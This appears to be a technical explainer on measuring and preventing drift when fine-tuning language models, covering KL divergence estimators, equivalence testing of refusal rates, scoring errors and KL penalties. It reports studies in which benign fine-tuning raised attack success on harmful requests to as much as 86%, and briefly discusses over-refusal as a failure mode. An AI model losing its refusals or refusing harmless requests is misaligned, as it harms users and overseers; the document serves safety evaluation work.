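# Preventing drift when fine-tuning deployed language models

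## What drift is and why fine-tuning causes it

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that already works, usually on a modest set of examples of a new task. Companies and researchers do it to make a general model better at, say, answering insurance queries or writing database code. The training often changes other behavior too. A model tuned on arithmetic may start answering requests it used to refuse, or become less accurate in a subject the new data didn't cover. Drift is this unintended change in a model's outputs, compared with its outputs before fine-tuning.

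Given a prompt and any part of the answer already written, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the answer, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model is likely to refuse a prompt when it assigns high probability to the tokens that begin a refusal. The model computes all these probabilities using its weights, billions of parameters that it uses for every kind of prompt.

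### What training changes

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

−Σ log p(next token of the supplied answer | prompt, earlier tokens)

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss falls as the model gives the supplied answers higher probability. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well and lowers that of the rest. With verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) stress in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement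 learning therefore starts from answers the original model already gives with some probability, while SFT can pull a model towards answers it would hardly ever have written.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits which parameters training can change, so developers can combine it with any of these objectives. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so that a layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. B starts at zero, so the tuned model initially behaves exactly like the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the trainable part can make up as little as 0.01% of the whole. The model's behaviour can still change on any input, including harmful requests, because the layer adds BAx for every x.

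### What counts as drift

Loss of old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, is one form of drift. Drift can also weaken refusals or make answers less consistent, and some drift is welcome. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, and the share of its answers that an automatic judge flagged as harmful fell from 27% to 8%. This is still drift, because the mathematics training wasn't intended to reduce harmful answers.

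Engineers also use "drift" to describe a change in the incoming data, as when customers start asking about a new product or a hospital begins to see different patients. The model itself has not changed in this case. Fine-tuning may well be the remedy, but it brings the risk of drift in the sense used above. Outputs can also change, sometimes a great deal, when a company rents a model over the internet and the provider replaces it with a newer one. The customer trained nothing and usually cannot get the old model's weights to compare. A developer who fine-tunes a model normally can make this comparison, by keeping a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model, and giving both models the same prompts.

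### KL divergence

The standard way to express how far apart the two models are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

KL divergence is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. People often call it a distance, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it fails the formal requirements for one, because swapping P and Q changes the result. Reverse KL puts the fine-tuned model first and so averages over that model's outputs, while forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs.

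Suppose that, on some harmful request, the reference model opens with a refusal with probability 0.9 and with compliance with probability 0.1, and that after fine-tuning the two are even, at 0.5 each. Then

reverse KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

forward KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

The two figures are fairly close here. They separate when one of the models gives an outcome almost no probability:

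| Reference model (refuse / comply) | Fine-tuned model (refuse / comply) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 2.22 | 3.82 |

Reverse KL rises most when the tuned model often does something that the reference model almost never did, as in the second row, while forward KL rises most when the tuned model almost never does something that the reference model usually did, as in the third. In the third row, forward KL would grow without limit as the probability of refusal approached zero, but reverse KL could not exceed ln 10, about 2.3 nats. For full answers, the sum covers too many possible texts to list, so in practice people estimate it from samples.

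A KL figure also depends on the prompts it is averaged over. Two models can agree almost perfectly on arithmetic questions and disagree badly on harmful ones. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in an idealised case where the original model is already optimal at a behaviour such as refusing, the damage to that behaviour equals the forward KL averaged over prompts that call for it. Those prompts may look nothing like the fine-tuning prompts.

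Divergence on the new task partly predicts how much the model's other behavior changes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL measured only on the new task predicted the loss of old skills. The fit was very good in a small image-classifying network (R² of 0.96, the figure Lambert quotes) and looser in language models (0.71). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or about a quarter of the variance. Someone who cares about refusals should therefore measure divergence on prompts the model ought to refuse.

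### Why harmless data changes refusals

The only data in the SFT loss above are the training prompts and answers. The loss has no term for how the model responds to harmful requests or how much it differs from the original model. Many settings of the weights fit the training answers about equally well but can behave very differently on other prompts. Training ends at one of these settings, and the loss does not favor those that still refuse harmful requests.

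Behaviours share weights, so an update that makes one answer likelier also shifts the probabilities of answers to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland (2025) study this influence step by step in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends that work, finds that the strength of the influence depends on how similar the two examples' gradients are, meaning how similarly training on each would change the weights. In a classifier of handwritten digits, training on a picture of a 4 also makes "4" a likelier label for a picture of a 9. Two examples can be similar in this way even if their topics differ. A request for a recipe and a request for a poison have little in common morally, but a fluent, obliging list of steps would satisfy both.

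Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, brought the problem to wide attention. Most of their experiments used data meant to do damage, but one set used ordinary instruction data with no harmful content. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, then posed 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Another ordinary dataset, Dolly, gave somewhat smaller rises. For Llama they had followed Meta's recommended settings; higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made matters worse. They offered two possible causes, plain forgetting of the safety training and a built-in tension between being helpful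 and being harmless, without testing either. (Narrowly harmful data can produce broad misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, which is a separate puzzle.)

Later researchers looked for the culprits among the training examples. On the gradient-conflict account, a minority of benign examples happen to push the weights in directions that weaken refusals, and a developer who filtered them out would be safe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, put this to the test. They took Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each as released and in two versions with extra safety training, and fine-tuned all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, which comes to 25 updates. Attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, went from between 0 and 7% to between 60 and 86%. They then repeated the Llama runs with the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety,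 ranked by two published methods:

| Llama-3.1-8B version | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 added safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 added safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The low-conflict data did less harm in five of the six comparisons and more in the sixth. Attack success was at least 52% in all six. So conflict affects how bad the loss is, but a developer who removes the conflicting examples still has a model that answers most harmful requests.

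Guo and colleagues propose instead that safety training mostly teaches a model to route harmful requests it already recognises to a refusal, and that this routing happens late in the network and breaks easily. Their best evidence is that copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins, restored 97% of the original preference for refusal tokens over compliant ones. Recovery was also easy. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after the 100-example runs, and starting the reply with an apology cut it from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Refusals should be harder to restore if the model had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests.

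The study's other claim, that general ability suffers only mildly, holds better for Qwen than for Llama. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the Qwen models lost 3 to 5 points after 100 examples, while the Llama models lost 14 to 16. After 5,000 examples, the Llama models scored 28 to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. These results come from harsh training runs. With LoRA, attack success was 0.1 to 24.5% after 100 examples and 9 to 59% after 5,000.

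Two other explanations concern the path the weights take during training. Springer and colleagues prove that training on an unrelated task can weaken refusals even when its first steps do little harm. Refusals seem to depend on a small number of directions among billions, so a random step barely affects them. But where the curvature of the training loss couples the new task to those directions, it bends the path into them, and the damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early on. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. The researchers first trained a copy on harmful answers to find the direction in which the weights become less safe, then measured how far benign training moved them that way. The weights moved steadily in that direction. Over the first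 stretch, which covered most of the distance, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4, so an early test would have shown little cause for concern. The score then dropped below 1, although the weights were moving more slowly.

Large losses are not inevitable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA on four tasks with checkable answers and kept the checkpoint with the best task accuracy, as a practitioner would. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first passes over the data and then less common, and the two 8-billion-parameter models finished, on average, close to where they had begun. The glaring exceptions were partly due to the judge. Models trained to answer with a single letter did the same for harmful requests, and the judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. The result depends on the model, learning rate, number of passes and grader, so a figure such as 86%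 describes one setup and is little guide to fine-tuning in general.

### The trade-off

The settings that teach a task fastest also tend to change the model's other behavior. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate gave better accuracy on most tasks and a larger rise in attack success for all three models. A developer who checks only task accuracy will therefore usually choose the higher rate.

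Most methods for limiting drift have a setting that trades new learning against keeping old behaviour. In LoRA it can be the rank, the width of the added matrices, which *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) describes as a knob between learning and forgetting. In methods that penalise change, it is the weight of the penalty. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) finds that a heavier penalty preserves more of the old skills but makes the model learn less, or more slowly. At its extreme, the setting gives back the original model, with no drift and no new skill, so showing that a method reduces drift proves little. Methods should be compared by how much old behaviour they keep at a given level of success on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning in this way, training dozens of models with different settings and plotting scores on the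 new task against scores on old ones. At equal success on the new task, reinforcement learning kept more of the old skills.

The trade-off between accuracy and safety also varies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished LoRA update to keep it close to the direction of the original safety training. On school mathematics with Llama-8B, plain LoRA reached 68.5% accuracy with 6.9% harmful answers. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint reduced harmful answers to 2.5% but lost nearly all the accuracy gain, scoring 49.7% compared with 45.9% before fine-tuning. Another SafeLoRA checkpoint scored 67.8% with 3.2% harmful answers. On Qwen-8B, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint had higher accuracy and fewer harmful answers than plain LoRA.

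## Measuring how far a model has moved

Before training, the developer runs the reference model on a fixed set of prompts and records its answers, its scores on behaviour tests and, where the weights are available, some of its internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer). After training, and ideally at a few checkpoints during it, the developer runs the new model on the same prompts, computes the KL divergence between the two models and repeats the tests. The prompts should include harmful requests that the model ought to refuse, harmless requests that sound harmful, and ordinary requests from outside the new task.

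When a tuned model is compared with the original, all other settings have to stay the same, including those that look unimportant. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran Qwen3 models of four sizes with their "thinking" mode off and then on. The weights were identical, yet the share of unsafe final answers rose at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 points. A developer who tested the original in one mode and the tuned model in the other could easily mistake this for drift. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) measured KL at the first token of the reply to some 250 opening messages from real chats. The training software cut long prompts to 512 tokens, which in 30 cases removed the end of the chat template, the formatting that marks where the reply begins. Two fine-tuned versions then had an average KL of 1.02 and 2.01 nats.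 When the prompts were cut from the start instead, the averages were 1.35 and 2.44.

### Computing KL exactly

At a single position in an answer, software can compute KL exactly. It gives both models the same prompt and the same earlier tokens and compares the probabilities they return. Write T(v) for the fine-tuned model's probability of token v and R(v) for the reference model's. The reverse KL at that position is

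Σ T(v) ln [T(v) / R(v)],

with one term for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them.

The KL for a whole answer is the sum of these figures over all positions, averaged over the answers a model might write. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) recommends sampling answers, computing the exact KL at each position, adding up the results for each answer and averaging the totals. The estimate is right on average and never negative. The method adds little computation because the models work out the full set of probabilities anyway.

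Estimating reverse KL requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so the developer has to generate new ones for every checkpoint. Estimating forward KL requires answers from the reference model, which the developer can generate once, before training, and reuse throughout. In both cases, the answers should be sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, not at the lower temperature that many products use to favour likely tokens. Answers in a training set generally come from neither model. A developer can still compare the models at each position in such an answer, but the total isn't the KL between the two models' answers.

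### Estimating KL from samples

Some training software keeps only the probability of each token that the model actually chose, which isn't enough for the full sum. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimators for this situation. Draw a sample x from the fine-tuned model, either a token or a whole answer, and let r = R(x) / T(x). Then

k1 = −ln r

k2 = (ln r)² / 2

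k3 = (r − 1) − ln r,

and the average of any of these over many samples estimates the reverse KL.

k1 is just the definition of KL applied to one sample, so it is right on average. It is also noisy: it comes out negative whenever the reference model gives x the higher probability, and the positive and negative values cancel only over many samples. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average is not quite the KL. The two nearly agree while the models are close and separate as the models do. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over samples from the fine-tuned model, r averages Σ T(x) · R(x)/T(x) = Σ R(x) = 1, so the extra term averages zero and introduces no bias. It tends to be high when k1 is low, which removes much of the noise. And since ln r is never more than r − 1, k3 can't be negative.

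Schulman tried the estimators on pairs of normal distributions (bell curves), for which the true KL is known. Bias and standard deviation here are multiples of the true value:

| Estimator | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

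If the true KL is 0.005, reducing the standard error to a tenth of that takes about 40,000 samples with the k1 estimator and about 200 with k3.

The test that favored k3 used two similar bell curves, and fine-tuning can produce much less tidy distributions. In the earlier example, the probability of a refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.01, which gives a reverse KL of 2.22 nats. When the tuned model complies, k3 is 1.39, but in the rare case that it refuses, r is 90 and k3 is 84.5. The standard deviation of a single sample is therefore 8.3 for k3, compared with only 0.7 for k1. A set of 100 samples also has a 37% chance of containing no refusals, in which case the k3 estimate is 1.39, well below the true value. So k3 is least reliable when the tuned model has almost stopped doing something the original usually did, which is the kind of drift a developer most wants to catch.

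Amini and colleagues saw the same thing in a real model. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated the KL from the original model over whole reviews. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave an average of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and calculating the KL exactly at each position gave the same average with a standard deviation of 0.11. k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its large standard deviation came from occasional negative reviews, which were far more probable under the original model than under the tuned one. They attributed k3's low average to numerical instability.

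k3 also depends on the samples coming from the right model. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that on tokens from any other source the result is still a non-negative measure of divergence but no longer estimates either KL. Someone who runs k3 over the supplied answers in an SFT dataset will get a plausible number that means something else.

### Why per-token figures mislead

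A KL figure may be an average per token or a total per answer. The total is the average multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer, so a small average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over a 200-token answer.

Pinsker's inequality shows how much this matters. The total variation between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers, for instance the set of all harmful answers. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

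total variation ≤ √(KL / 2).

At 2 nats the right-hand side is 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the inequality does not rule out a model going from never giving harmful answers to giving nothing else. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which is tighter for large divergences, lowers the limit only to 0.93. To guarantee that the rate of harmful answers has moved by no more than 5 percentage points, the KL would have to be at most 0.005 nats per answer, or 0.000025 nats per token for a 200-token answer.

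Averaging also hides where in the answer the change occurred. If the model from the earlier example, whose chance of opening with a refusal falls from 90% to 50%, is otherwise unchanged, the first token contributes 0.51 nats and the other 199 contribute nothing. The average is then 0.0026 nats per token, about a quarter of the figure that seemed negligible above. A model that has only picked up a new house style could show a much higher average.

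Measuring only the first token can miss changes later in the answer. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compares models tuned on telecoms data with base models that had no safety training, token by token, on harmful telecoms requests. The tuned models differed a good deal from the base models over the first few tokens, then quickly came to resemble them. Such a model may begin "I cannot, but" and go on to answer. Plotting the KL at each position would show changes both in the opening tokens and later in the answer.

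Averages over prompts have the same weakness. If 95 prompts out of 100 show no divergence and the other five show 2 nats each, the mean is only 0.1 nats. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that when a training method limits the average loss of safety, a model can stay within the limit while its answers to a small group of safety prompts get much worse. The paper proposes keeping the loss below a threshold on most prompts individually. The equivalent for measurement is to report the share of prompts whose divergence exceeds a threshold and to read the answers to the prompts with the highest divergence.

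### What KL can show about harm

If the KL on a set of harmful requests is very small, Pinsker's inequality limits how far the refusal rate on those requests can have moved. *DataShield* (2026) found that a small KL and a stable refusal rate went together in practice. Models fine-tuned on ordinary examples that its method rated as low-risk for safety stayed close to the original on a benchmark of harmful prompts.

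The guarantee covers only the prompts and surrounding instructions used to measure the KL. Latif and colleagues trained a model with a safety instruction in its prompt and tested it without one, since people who download an open model may leave the instruction out. A small KL measured with the instruction would not limit how much the model could change without it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task predicts forgetting, but they measured forgetting with tests of knowledge, common sense, coding, truthfulness and instruction-following. None of these tests checked whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the finding doesn't show that KL predicts changes in refusal.

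A large KL is even harder to interpret, because the tuned model may have become dangerous or may have switched to shorter sentences. KL measures only how much the probabilities changed, so replacing "Certainly" with "Sure" can raise it as much as replacing a refusal with compliance. KL can show that the model has changed and on which prompts, but someone still has to read or score the answers.

### Changes in internal features

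A developer with access to the weights can also check whether the model still distinguishes internally between, for example, harmful and harmless requests. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, do this by feeding the model many examples of each kind and recording the activations at the last token of the input. They average the activations within each group, measure the distance between the two averages, and divide the distance in the tuned model by the distance in the original. A ratio below 1 means the two groups have moved closer together. Across the seven traits they examined, changes in this ratio correlated with changes in behaviour, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value. The correlation was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so developers have to work out what a falling ratio means for each trait.

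This is a useful warning sign, and it needs no judge to score answers, but relying on it alone would be risky. If Guo and colleagues are right that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but fail to route them to a refusal, the two groups could stay well apart inside a model that has stopped refusing. Cruder internal measures do worse. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved and how many had changed, and neither consistently tracked forgetting.

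### Showing that behaviour has not changed

Behaviour tests are the most direct evidence, but small tests give imprecise results. Suppose the original model refuses 87% of 200 harmful prompts. The standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 200), or 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±4.7 points. Now suppose the tuned model refuses 82% of another 200. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 2. This interval includes zero, so a conventional test finds no significant difference. The data are as compatible with a fall of 10 points as with no change, although many people would take the result as evidence that the model is unchanged.

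Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The testers agree in advance on an equivalence margin, the largest change they will treat as no change, and then try to show that the true difference lies inside it. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), amounts to checking whether the 90% interval for the difference fits entirely within the margin. The interval can lie inside the margin, outside it, or across its edge, in which case the result is inconclusive. In the example above, even the 90% interval runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 1, so the result is inconclusive with the 5-point margin that Elcock and colleagues use.

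With a refusal rate of 87% and a 5-point margin, the number of prompts n must satisfy

1.645 × √(2 × 0.87 × 0.13 / n) ≤ 0.05,

which gives about 245 prompts per model. And that is the best case, in which the two models happen to score exactly the same. If the tuned model scores 2 points lower, only 3 points of the margin are left and the test needs far more prompts. A developer who wants a good chance of passing when nothing has really changed should plan for about 775.

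Comparing the two models prompt by prompt on the same prompts makes the measured difference much more precise, because the difficulty of each prompt largely cancels out. The last column below assumes that the verdict changes on 10% of prompts.

| Situation, with a 5-point margin | Prompts per model, models treated as independent | Same prompts, compared one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference is zero | 245 | 110 |
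| Tuned model scores 2 points lower | 720 | 300 |
| 80% chance of passing if nothing has changed | 775 | 340 |

Many safety tests are around this size or smaller. The basic English version of SORRY-Bench, a common test, has 440 prompts, and the standard part of HarmBench has 200.

The simple formula for the standard error is unreliable for rates near 0% and 100%. If none of 200 answers is harmful, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were known to be zero. Wilson's interval, which Elcock et al. and Latif et al. both use, allows for a rate of up to 1.9%.

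### Faults in scoring

Using more prompts reduces only the error that comes from the choice of prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined other sources of variation. They fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on two everyday instruction datasets, five times each, changing only the random seed, and ran SORRY-Bench on every checkpoint. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but the amount varied. In the worst case, Llama after four passes over the Dolly data, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also varied when the same model was tested repeatedly, generally more so after fine-tuning than before. Given the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students, one model gave a reprimand the first time and wrote the abuse the next. A higher temperature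 raised the average harm score for Llama but made no clear difference for Mistral.

A developer who plans to release one particular model can tolerate some of this variation, since models trained with other seeds will never reach users. The developer still needs to repeat the test at whatever settings users can choose. But anyone who claims that one training method is safer than another needs several training runs of each, because a 5-point difference between single runs means little if changing the seed alone can produce a 9-point difference.

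Measuring drift is more complicated when a model is available only through a company's interface. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, its harm score fell, which they took as a sign that OpenAI adds its own safeguards. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions, and they had to drop ten of the questions.

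The scoring program itself can be wrong in a way that looks just like drift. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 24 phrases such as "I cannot" near the beginning. The phrases had straight apostrophes. After training on legal text, Llama 3.2 1B often wrote its refusals with curly ones, so the program missed them and counted each as a successful attack. Attack success appeared to rise from 13.0% to 70.2%, and the first version of the paper reported a collapse in safety. With the apostrophes handled correctly, it had gone from 8.5% to 10.2%. (The revised paper still contains a leftover conclusion with the old figures.)

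The same program scored both models, but its flaw didn't cancel out in the comparison because fine-tuning had changed the model's typography, so the flaw affected the tuned model far more than the original. Reading a few dozen of the supposed successes would have exposed the mistake. Even with the apostrophes fixed, keyword matching counts a rambling or irrelevant reply as a successful attack.

Language models used as judges avoid this problem but have others. One judge, mentioned earlier, marked single-letter replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise checking how coherent the replies are before trusting any safety score. They also found that the choice of test can reverse the result. With the same judge scoring both tests, Llama-8B trained on school mathematics was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a set of prompts from BeaverTails. Medical and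 legal models show similar disagreements. Measures of harm and refusal can also conflict. As the smallest model in their study was trained on everyday instructions, its harmfulness score fell while it complied with more of the requests. A model can comply harmlessly, so neither score is necessarily wrong, but a developer who reports only one of them should say which.

Most safety tests reward refusing. As Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score and be useless. Fine-tuning could push a model in that direction, and a test with only harmful prompts would record the change as an improvement. XSTest was built to detect excessive refusal. It pairs 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts, so their results can't show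 whether any of their models had started refusing safe ones. A developer should run both sets and apply an equivalence margin to each.

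## Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning

The SFT loss has no term for how far the model moves from the original, so the most direct remedy is to add one:

loss = task loss + β × KL(fine-tuned model ‖ reference model)

Both terms are usually averages over the tokens of the supplied answers. The KL coefficient β (some papers write λ) sets how strongly the loss penalizes divergence from the reference model. At β = 0 the loss is that of ordinary SFT, and as β grows the best solution approaches the reference model.

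### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts and their supplied answers. The fine-tuned model and the frozen reference model each process this text in one forward pass, producing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. At each position in the answer, the software computes the task loss from the fine-tuned model's probability for the supplied token, and the KL from both models' full sets of probabilities. It then adds the KL, multiplied by β, to the task loss. A backward pass computes how each trainable weight affects the total, and the optimiser adjusts those weights. Neither model generates text during the step, so the penalty compares their predictions only on the supplied answers.

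The gradient shows how the two terms interact. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. As before, T(v) and R(v) are the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the reference model give to token v. The gradient of the task loss on a token's score is T(v) − 1 for the supplied token and T(v) for every other token. The gradient of the reverse KL, which *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives in full, is

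T(v) × [ln(T(v)/R(v)) − KL],

multiplied by β. A negative gradient raises the score at the next step and a positive one lowers it. At the first step the two models are identical, so the penalty's gradient is zero however large β is. The penalty starts to act only once the model has moved.

Suppose the reference model gives the supplied token a probability of 0.1 and training has raised it to 0.5. The task gradient on that token's score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which pushes the score up. The KL at this position is 0.51 nats, so the penalty adds β × 0.5 × (ln 5 − 0.51), or about 0.55β, to the gradient on the score, which pushes it down. The penalty cancels about a tenth of the task gradient at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 it exceeds the task gradient and the probability falls.

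Training settles where the two gradients cancel. If the supplied token at some position is always the same and the model is free to fit it, the resting point can be calculated. For a token that starts at 0.1:

| β | Final probability, reverse KL penalty | Final probability, forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 0.9999 | 0.991 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.918 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
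| 5 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With reverse KL, a coefficient of 0.1 or less hardly restrains the model here. Even complete certainty about this token gives a divergence of only ln 10 = 2.3 nats, so the penalty is at most 0.23 nats. Forward KL grows without limit as the probabilities of the other tokens approach zero, so even a small coefficient keeps those probabilities above zero. Adding the forward KL penalty is the same as training on a blended target, in which the supplied token has weight 1/(1 + β) and the reference model's probabilities have weight β/(1 + β). Real training is more complicated, because answers vary and all positions share the same weights, but a large model that sees the same few thousand examples several times can come close to this case.

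### Forward or reverse

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most once the model has nearly stopped doing something. In the earlier example, where the probability of a refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the gradient that would restore the refusal is 0.89 for forward KL and 0.07 for reverse KL. If the probability falls to 0.0001, the gradients are 0.90 and about 0.001. The reverse gradient shrinks because it is multiplied by T(v).

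*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the direction of the KL divergence had a large effect when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to match a teacher's probabilities. The model scored 38% on questions about recent news with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. The gap was smaller on tool use, 66% against 56%, where the model could already do part of the task. But in that method the model learns the task through the KL term, which has to raise the probability of tokens the model rates as unlikely. A KL penalty mainly has to preserve existing probabilities, which is easier because the model starts out identical to the reference. Even so, reverse KL will do little to restore a refusal once its probability has collapsed.

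*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared forward and reverse KL penalties on Llama-2-7B trained on medical questions. Forward KL gave higher accuracy, with the best coefficient around 0.1. The comparison used medical tests, so it is better evidence about learning than about drift.

For protecting refusals, the gradients above favour forward KL, though some of the literature seems to recommend reverse KL. Lambert writes that reverse KL leaves old knowledge intact while forward KL pulls probability away from it. In that argument, forward KL stands for SFT and reverse KL for reinforcement learning, and both measure divergence from the new task's ideal answers, not from the reference model. Even there the order can flip. In a toy problem with bell curves, *Retaining by Doing* found that forward KL caused slightly less forgetting when the model had a single peak,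 and reverse KL caused less when it had several. Neither the argument nor the toy result settles which direction to use in a penalty.

### Anchor prompts

Most implementations compute the penalty on the fine-tuning data itself, as *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) does. This needs no extra data, but a mathematics dataset, for example, contains few requests that the model should refuse. So the penalty keeps the model close to the original on mathematics, where the developer wants it to change, and affects refusals only through shared weights.

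A KL penalty has some effect beyond the training examples. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) added one to two methods of selecting training data and measured KL on held-out examples. The held-out KL fell almost steadily as λ rose, with rank correlations between −0.90 and −0.95. But for the reasons given in the previous section, a lower average KL on held-out text does not show that the model still refuses the requests it refused before fine-tuning.

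A developer can instead compute the penalty on separate anchor prompts, such as harmful requests followed by the reference model's own refusals. The task loss and the penalty then apply to different text, so they no longer conflict on the same tokens. Each step takes more compute because the model must also process the anchor prompts, and the method begins to resemble replay of earlier data.

### The whole distribution or one token

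Computing the exact KL requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each token position. For a 2,048-token example and a vocabulary of 128,000, these probabilities take up about a gigabyte per model at 32-bit precision. Elcock and colleagues had to cut the number of examples each GPU processed at once from four to one.

The cheap alternative uses only the probability of the supplied token. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 744-billion-parameter model in this way, with a coefficient of 0.1 and Schulman's k3 estimator applied to the supplied tokens. The report labels the result a forward KL. As the previous section explained, k3 on tokens that neither model wrote estimates neither KL, and its gradient behaves quite differently from that of the real thing. With r = R(y)/T(y) for the supplied token y, adding this penalty to the ordinary SFT loss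 multiplies the task gradient by

1 − β(1 − r).

Once the supplied token is more likely than it was in the reference model, r is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, the penalty therefore shrinks the update by at most a tenth and never cancels it. The penalty also does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among other tokens.

Unlike the ordinary loss, Palmyra's task loss weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it, so the task gradient on unlikely tokens is small. By the same arithmetic, the penalty can hold a token near its original probability only if the reference model gave it less than about 2.5%. The combination mostly prevents the model from learning tokens that the original model gave very low probability. That may well be useful, but a reader would not expect it from a formula with a KL term.

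### Memory and time

Training all the weights with a penalty means storing a second copy of the model. Zhu and colleagues measured the cost for Llama-2-7B on one GPU:

| Method | Memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, all weights | 39.0 GB | 0.524 hours |
| With KL penalty, all weights | 88.0 GB | 0.648 hours |
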